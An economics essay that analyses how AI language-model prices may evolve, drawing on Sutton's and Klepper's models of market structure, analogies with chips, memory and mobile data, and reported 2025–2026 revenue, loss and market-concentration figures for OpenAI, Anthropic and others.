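Suppose a seller charges $0.99 for each customer question its AI agent resolves. Each attempt costs the seller $0.20 and succeeds half the time, so a resolved question costs $0.40 and the gross margin is about 60%. If a better model succeeds nine times in ten at the same cost per attempt, the cost per resolved question falls to $0.22 and the margin rises to 78%. A customer who paid by the token would receive that saving automatically, but one who pays a fixed price per result receives it only if a competitor forces the price down.

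In 2023 Intercom, which makes customer-service software, began charging $0.99 for each question that its AI agent, Fin, resolved. It still charged that in 2025, although the price of matching a 2023 model had fallen enormously. This is one of the few cases in which a pricing method has clearly kept an AI price steady. However, Intercom mostly buys its models from other companies, which were still cutting their prices, so Intercom benefited from the cheaper tokens and the model makers did not keep their own prices steady.

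OpenAI has not yet made the change that Friar wants. It set all of its 2026 model prices per million tokens. Charging by result is easiest when the buyer and seller can agree on whether the work is finished, as they usually can when the job is answering a customer's question. Customers can also compare sellers' prices most easily for those jobs. The quality of a legal brief or a large software project is harder to judge, so a seller could keep its price higher for longer, but it would also have more disputes with customers over whether they had to pay.

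## Training costs, losses and how many sellers survive

In the two-seller example, a price equal to running cost left nothing to pay for training, which a laboratory has to do repeatedly. Suppose a laboratory spends $10 billion a year on training and research to keep its models current, and supplying a million tokens costs it $1. If it charges $1.25 per million tokens, it must sell 40,000 trillion tokens a year to break even, about three times OpenRouter's annual volume at its November 2026 rate.

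An AI laboratory that stops training will soon have an outdated model, whereas the maker of a word processor could cut its spending and keep selling the old version for years. The best AI model now stays the best for only weeks or months, so training is a fixed cost that recurs every year. If every seller charges no more than its running cost, some of them must leave the market, find someone else to pay for training, or stop undercutting each other.

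### Why a bigger market may not have more sellers

In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton asked whether a growing market makes room for more firms. Suppose buyers spend a fixed total S each year, and n equal firms each choose how much to supply. The price is then n/(n − 1) times the running cost, and each firm earns S/n² before fixed costs. If the fixed cost is F, firms enter until S/n² equals F, so

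n = √(S/F)

When the market grows and F stays the same, more firms enter and the price approaches running cost. Sutton's main argument concerns markets where a firm can win customers by spending more on quality. A larger market then makes a better product more valuable, so every firm spends more, and the extra spending uses up the profit that would have attracted entrants. If improving quality by 1% raises the fixed cost by β%, the number of firms satisfies

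n + 1/n − 2 = β/2

The size of the market does not appear in this equation. The table compares a fixed cost of $4 billion with a cost that rises in this way, assuming β = 4.

| Buyers' yearly spending | Sellers, fixed cost of $4 billion | Price above running cost | Sellers, rising fixed cost | Fixed cost per seller | Price above running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 5 | 25% | 3.7 | $7 billion | 37% |
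| $400 billion | 10 | 11% | 3.7 | $29 billion | 37% |
| $1,600 billion | 20 | 5% | 3.7 | $115 billion | 37% |

Sutton tested the idea on 20 food and drink industries in six countries. Large countries had room for many makers of plain products such as salt and sugar, but a few firms dominated heavily advertised products even in the largest markets.

Nobody has measured β for language models. Developers have generally needed several times as much computing for each clear improvement, which suggests that β is high. A high β leaves room for more firms because each gains less by outspending its rivals. At a β of 8, the equation gives nearly six sellers. The result also depends on buyers moving to better models, but most tokens go to models well below the frontier, where staying in business costs much less.

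### Why industries lose most of their firms

Steven Klepper's *Entry, Exit, Growth, and Innovation over the Product Life Cycle* (1996) gives a different reason for concentration. In his model, firms do research to lower their production costs, and a large firm gains more from a given cost reduction because it produces more. Suppose a $200 million project would cut the cost of a million tokens by $0.10 for a year, after which rivals copy it. A firm selling 10,000 trillion tokens a year would save $1 billion. A firm selling 500 trillion would save only $50 million, so it doesn't start the project. Large firms' costs therefore fall faster, they expand, and the price drops until newcomers can't enter and small firms leave.

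The American car industry had about 270 manufacturers in 1909 and nine by 1941. Prices fell steeply while many of those firms disappeared. Ford cut the price of its Model T from $850 in 1908 to less than $300 in 1924. Falling prices can thus drive firms out of a market, and their exit need not stop prices from falling further.

In Klepper's model, early entrants have an advantage because they have had the most time to grow. That advantage has so far been weaker in AI. OpenAI's market share fell from 65% to 34% between early 2023 and early 2026 by Du's count, and DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13% within 18 months. Published research and open-weight models let latecomers start from methods that others paid to discover.

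### Advanced chips, memory and mobile data

Around 25 companies could make the most advanced chips in the early 2000s. Evans cites Rock's Law, the observation that the cost of a leading factory doubles every four years. As costs rose, companies gradually stopped building these factories, and by about 2020 only TSMC, Samsung and Intel were left near the front. Evans now counts only TSMC.

TSMC has kept its prices high. Khan and Mann (2020) estimated in *AI Chips* that it charged about $2,900 for a finished wafer (the disc that holds the chips) made with 2011 technology and about $17,000 for one made with 2020 technology. Even so, Evans notes, TSMC's net income last year was $53 billion, less than half of Apple's.

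Memory makers also faced rising factory costs, but a computer can use one company's standard memory as easily as another's. With a commodity like this, the balance between capacity and demand can affect prices more than the number of sellers does. About 20 companies made DRAM, a computer's main working memory, in the mid-1990s. Qimonda filed for bankruptcy in 2009 and Elpida in 2012, and Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron now make most of the world's supply. Prices still fell in 2023, when the three had too much capacity, and Micron lost $5.8 billion in that financial year. Demand from AI data centres then created a shortage. Reuters reported that Samsung raised its price for a 32-gigabyte module from $149 in September 2025 to $239 in November.

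Rising usage alone doesn't make sellers rich, as mobile data shows. Americans used 388 billion megabytes in 2010 and about 100 trillion in 2023, roughly 260 times as much, according to the industry association CTIA. In 2010 AT&T charged $25 a month for two gigabytes, and carriers later sold unlimited plans for a flat fee. Evans puts the industry's worldwide revenue at a trillion dollars a year and its capital spending at $200 billion, yet operators' share prices have barely changed in 20 years. Most of the profit went to companies that built products on top of the networks.

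Evans prefers to compare AI companies to mobile operators rather than to the companies that laid fibre-optic cables during the dotcom boom. Most of the cost of fibre was in digging the trench, so extra traffic cost little to carry. Mobile operators, like AI companies, have to buy more equipment as use grows. But mobile operators need licences for radio spectrum, which usually limit a country to a few networks. AI has no such limit, so its sellers could face more competition.

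### What it costs to train a leading model

The table gives estimates from the Stanford AI Index, which Taboga cites, DeepSeek's own figure, and Du's figure for GPT-4.5.

| Model | Year of release | Estimated computing cost of training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | $79 million |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 2023 | $192 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | $170 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | $5.6 million |
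| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | $340 million |

By these estimates, OpenAI's spending on a large training run more than quadrupled in two years, while the cost of a chip factory takes eight years to quadruple. DeepSeek's figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, and Taboga notes that later analyses questioned the company's cost claims. Du attributes the 63-fold cost gap between GPT-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek's more economical design, since American and Chinese developers paid about the same for each unit of computing. The design contributed to the gap, but so did OpenAI's choice to use 115 times as much computing.

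Du finds that a model with a 1% higher training cost has a 0.43% higher token price, and infers that sellers pass on part of the cost. The estimate uses only 18 models, and it is not significant at the 5% level when Du allows for errors that vary in size between models. In the two-seller example, training costs do not affect the price once a firm has paid them. The correlation more likely arises because expensive training produces larger models, which cost more to run, and better models, which customers pay more for.

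A single training run is now a small part of what an AI laboratory spends. The $340 million that OpenAI spent on GPT-4.5 would be 2% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Laboratories also pay for experiments, failed runs and researchers. Anthropic's total compute bill that quarter was $9.9 billion, so if 25% to 50% of it went on training and research, that compute cost about $2.5 billion to $5 billion.

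### Revenue and losses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 show costs of $34 billion, according to press reports summarised in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Close to half of that went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* gives figures for the third quarter of 2026. Almazora's (2026) *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* reports Anthropic's loss for 2025, and Nolan gives the company's quarterly results for 2026.

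| Period | Company | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | OpenAI | $13.1 billion | −$20.9 billion |
| 2025 | Anthropic | $2.5 billion in the first nine months | a loss of over $8 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | $11.6 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | $10 billion | −$10.9 billion, adjusted |

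The companies count revenue and profit differently. Anthropic counts as revenue everything customers pay for its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and records the cloud companies' share as a marketing cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Its third-quarter operating loss includes $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. By its own adjusted measure, it made about $2.5 billion.

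Revenue growth explains most of the fall in Anthropic's compute spending per dollar of revenue. In the last quarter of 2025 the company took in 67 cents for each dollar it spent on compute, or about $1.50 of compute per dollar of revenue, according to Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026). It spent about 71 cents per dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, calculated by subtracting the second quarter from the half-year total in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The figure fell to 48 cents in the second quarter and rose to 58 cents in the third, when quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% to 47%.

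Evans wrote in mid-2026 that training cost far more than the industry's revenue. That can't be true of Anthropic, whose total compute bill, including training, was about half of its revenue that spring. It could have been true of OpenAI in 2025, when its total costs were 2.6 times its revenue.

Neither company's net loss is much evidence about prices. Anthropic lost $80 billion in the first half of 2026 by standard accounting, but nearly all of that was an accounting charge. As the company's value rose, so did the value of its notes that investors could convert into shares, and it had to record that increase as a loss. Tully reports that Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash over the same six months.

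Long contracts are making more of the industry's costs fixed. Tully counts seven Anthropic infrastructure contracts worth $630 billion and reports that the company can't cancel about $441 billion (70%) of that. About $70 billion of Anthropic's commitments falls due within 12 months, while four quarters of revenue at the third-quarter level would total $68 billion. Anthropic therefore has to keep growing to cover both its existing commitments and its other costs.

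However, investors can keep a company going for a long time. Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion when it filed its prospectus (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). In November it sold 956 million new shares at $83 each, for about $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). It arranged a separate $26 billion share sale to a group that includes Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Micron, which sell chips to the AI industry (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments*, 2026). These suppliers benefit when laboratories keep training models, even if the laboratories earn little from it.

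### Entry, exit and concentration

Several well-funded companies have already stopped competing to build large AI models. Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in 2023, but Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff in March 2024. Later that year Amazon hired the leaders of Adept, and Google hired those of Character.AI, which gave up training its own large models. None of the three went bankrupt, and large companies hired their people, so these exits attracted less attention than the failures of car or memory makers.

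Other companies have entered or returned. Evans points out that Meta and Elon Musk's xAI both returned to the leaderboards within six months in 2026. Moonshot reached the top three on the Artificial Analysis index that July. The number of companies selling closed models on OpenRouter stopped growing in 2025, which Demirer and colleagues took as a sign that newcomers faced diminishing returns. They also counted 75 creators of open-weight models, so new firms were still arriving, mostly below the frontier.

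Translation scored as highly concentrated on the index of squared market shares, where a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. Du's index value for language models has more than halved.

| Quarter | Concentration index | Number of equal firms with the same score |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2023 | 4,558 | 2.2 |
| First quarter of 2024 | 3,215 | 3.1 |
| Third quarter of 2024 | 2,650 | 3.8 |
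| First quarter of 2025 | 2,290 | 4.4 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 2,086 | 4.8 |

Du calls the market "moderately concentrated", using the American antitrust agencies' old thresholds of 1,500 and 2,500. The agencies lowered these to 1,000 and 1,800 in December 2023, so the market still counts as highly concentrated. The four largest firms had 81% of it in early 2026, down from about 95% three years earlier.

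The measure of market share matters as much as the thresholds. Menlo's 2025 shares of business spending, 40% for Anthropic and 27% for OpenAI, add 2,329 to the index on their own, more than Du's total for the whole market. Demirer and colleagues also found that concentration on OpenRouter was much higher within particular kinds of work than across the platform, with scores of 3,000 to 5,000 for programming, health and marketing.

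Du cites Klepper's work in support of the falling index, but in Klepper's shakeout most firms leave and the survivors' shares grow, which would raise the index. The index has instead fallen for three years. If AI follows the car industry, the shakeout is still to come.

### Can volume make up for lower prices?

Selling more tokens helps to pay for training only if the price is higher than the cost of supplying them. If a seller charges $1 per million tokens, spends $0.40 to supply them and cuts its price by 40%, its margin falls from $0.60 to $0.20 per million. If its supply cost stays the same, it must then sell three times as many tokens to have the same amount left for training.

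| | Price | Running cost | Earned per million tokens | Volume needed to earn as much as before | Price elasticity needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | $1.00 | $0.40 | $0.60 | | |
| Price falls, cost doesn't | $0.60 | $0.40 | $0.20 | 3 times | 2.2 |
| Price and cost both fall by 40% | $0.60 | $0.24 | $0.36 | 1.7 times | 1.0 |

A price elasticity of demand of 1 is enough to maintain gross profit when lower costs allow the price cut, but far too low when the seller reduces its markup instead.

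Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity in three ways, using 32,539 daily observations of open-weight models on OpenRouter. Their simplest comparison gave 0.55, but it didn't adjust for quality, and better models both cost more and attract more use. Comparing hosts of the same model gave 1.08, and also adjusting for lasting differences between hosts and each model's popularity on the day gave 1.11. The margin of error around the last estimate runs from about 0.7 to 1.5, so the true value could be above or below 1.

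Those figures measure how readily customers move between hosts of one model. A host that cuts its price can increase its own sales by taking business from other hosts, without increasing total use. Demirer and colleagues therefore conclude that the elasticity of the whole market is substantially lower in the short run. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper hosts automatically, which makes customers look more sensitive to price than they are.

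Aubakirova and colleagues report a much smaller effect. In their chart of models on OpenRouter, a 10% lower price is associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07. They conclude that demand is fairly insensitive to price, but make no formal causal claim. The chart compares different models at their existing prices, so it can't show how much more people would use a model if its developer cut the price. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, cost about $1.94 per million tokens and was used far more than small models costing a few cents, because it was better.

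Both studies may also miss what happens over a year or more, because companies may need months to build products that use cheaper tokens. OpenRouter's traffic grew 46-fold in the year to November 2026. If Kedrosky's 13-fold fall in token prices applied there and caused all of that growth, the elasticity would be about 1.5. Better models and the spread of agents surely caused some of it, so the true figure is lower. Ramp's customers used more tokens in October as their average price fell, which implies an elasticity close to 1 over a single month, again assuming that lower prices caused all of the growth.

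With an elasticity between 1 and 1.5, revenue would grow as prices fall, but a seller would still be worse off after a cut like the one in the table's middle row. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the third quarter despite its price cuts, but its compute bill rose 77%.

### Commodity, lasting premium or shakeout

Evans thinks that, unless something changes, language models are on course to become low-margin infrastructure, like mobile data, with most of the profit going to companies that build products on top of them. He warns, however, that analogies can't predict an outcome. His scenario requires several laboratories to keep producing roughly equal models, as they do now, without any of them gaining a network effect (an advantage that grows with the number of users). It also requires most customers to buy finished products that can switch between models. Roytburg reports early signs of low-margin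 pricing, and notes that Morgan Stanley considers up to $300 billion of data-centre bonds vulnerable if token prices don't hold up.

Training costs complicate this forecast. Mobile operators earn little for their shareholders but still charge enough to replace their equipment. AI laboratories would likewise need to charge enough to cover training, unless they train less or companies such as Google and Meta pay for it with income from their other businesses. Commodity infrastructure in Evans's sense therefore means ordinary profits and prices well above the cost of running the chips.

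Investors who bought Anthropic's shares are betting that the most advanced models will keep commanding higher prices. The shares opened at $111.50, which valued the company at about $2 trillion. If shareholders eventually want a 5% return from profits, Anthropic would have to earn $100 billion a year. If a quarter of its revenue were profit, it would need $400 billion of revenue, about six times the third-quarter rate. Aubakirova and colleagues also expect closed models to keep their pricing power for critical work, although some of them work for Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI. Taboga expects large American companies to keep much of their profit, though more from what surrounds the model than from the model.

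Premiums will last only if better models keep arriving, many customers earn enough from the improvement to pay for it, and rivals take longer to catch up than they did in 2026. Evans adds that the model would have to do the whole job, because otherwise the companies that turn it into a product could take much of the value. Anthropic's plan seems to depend on a longer lead. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as saying that the company intends to use AI to improve AI, and expects to lose to its rivals if that fails.

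Klepper's and Sutton's work supports a forecast in which weak sellers leave and the survivors raise their prices. Evans, using the chip industry as his example, says this could happen but does not predict it. For it to happen, training costs must keep rising, investors must stop covering losses, and the remaining sellers must face no cheap alternative. Open-weight models make the last condition hard to meet, because hosts can keep selling them after their developers leave the market.

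Falling running costs might also hide the rise in price. In Sutton's model with a fixed market, a drop from five sellers to two raises the price from 1.25 to 2 times running cost, an increase of 60%. If running costs fell 30% a year, the fall would cancel that increase in about 16 months. The survivors may not want high prices either. Google, Meta and Alibaba can bear losses longer than a company that sells only models, and each has other businesses that benefit when AI is cheap.

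Government rules could raise prices without a shakeout. Evans notes that China is reportedly considering rules for open models, and that some people close to President Trump have suggested the same in the United States. Closed sellers would then lose their cheapest competitors, even if their own costs and model quality stayed the same.
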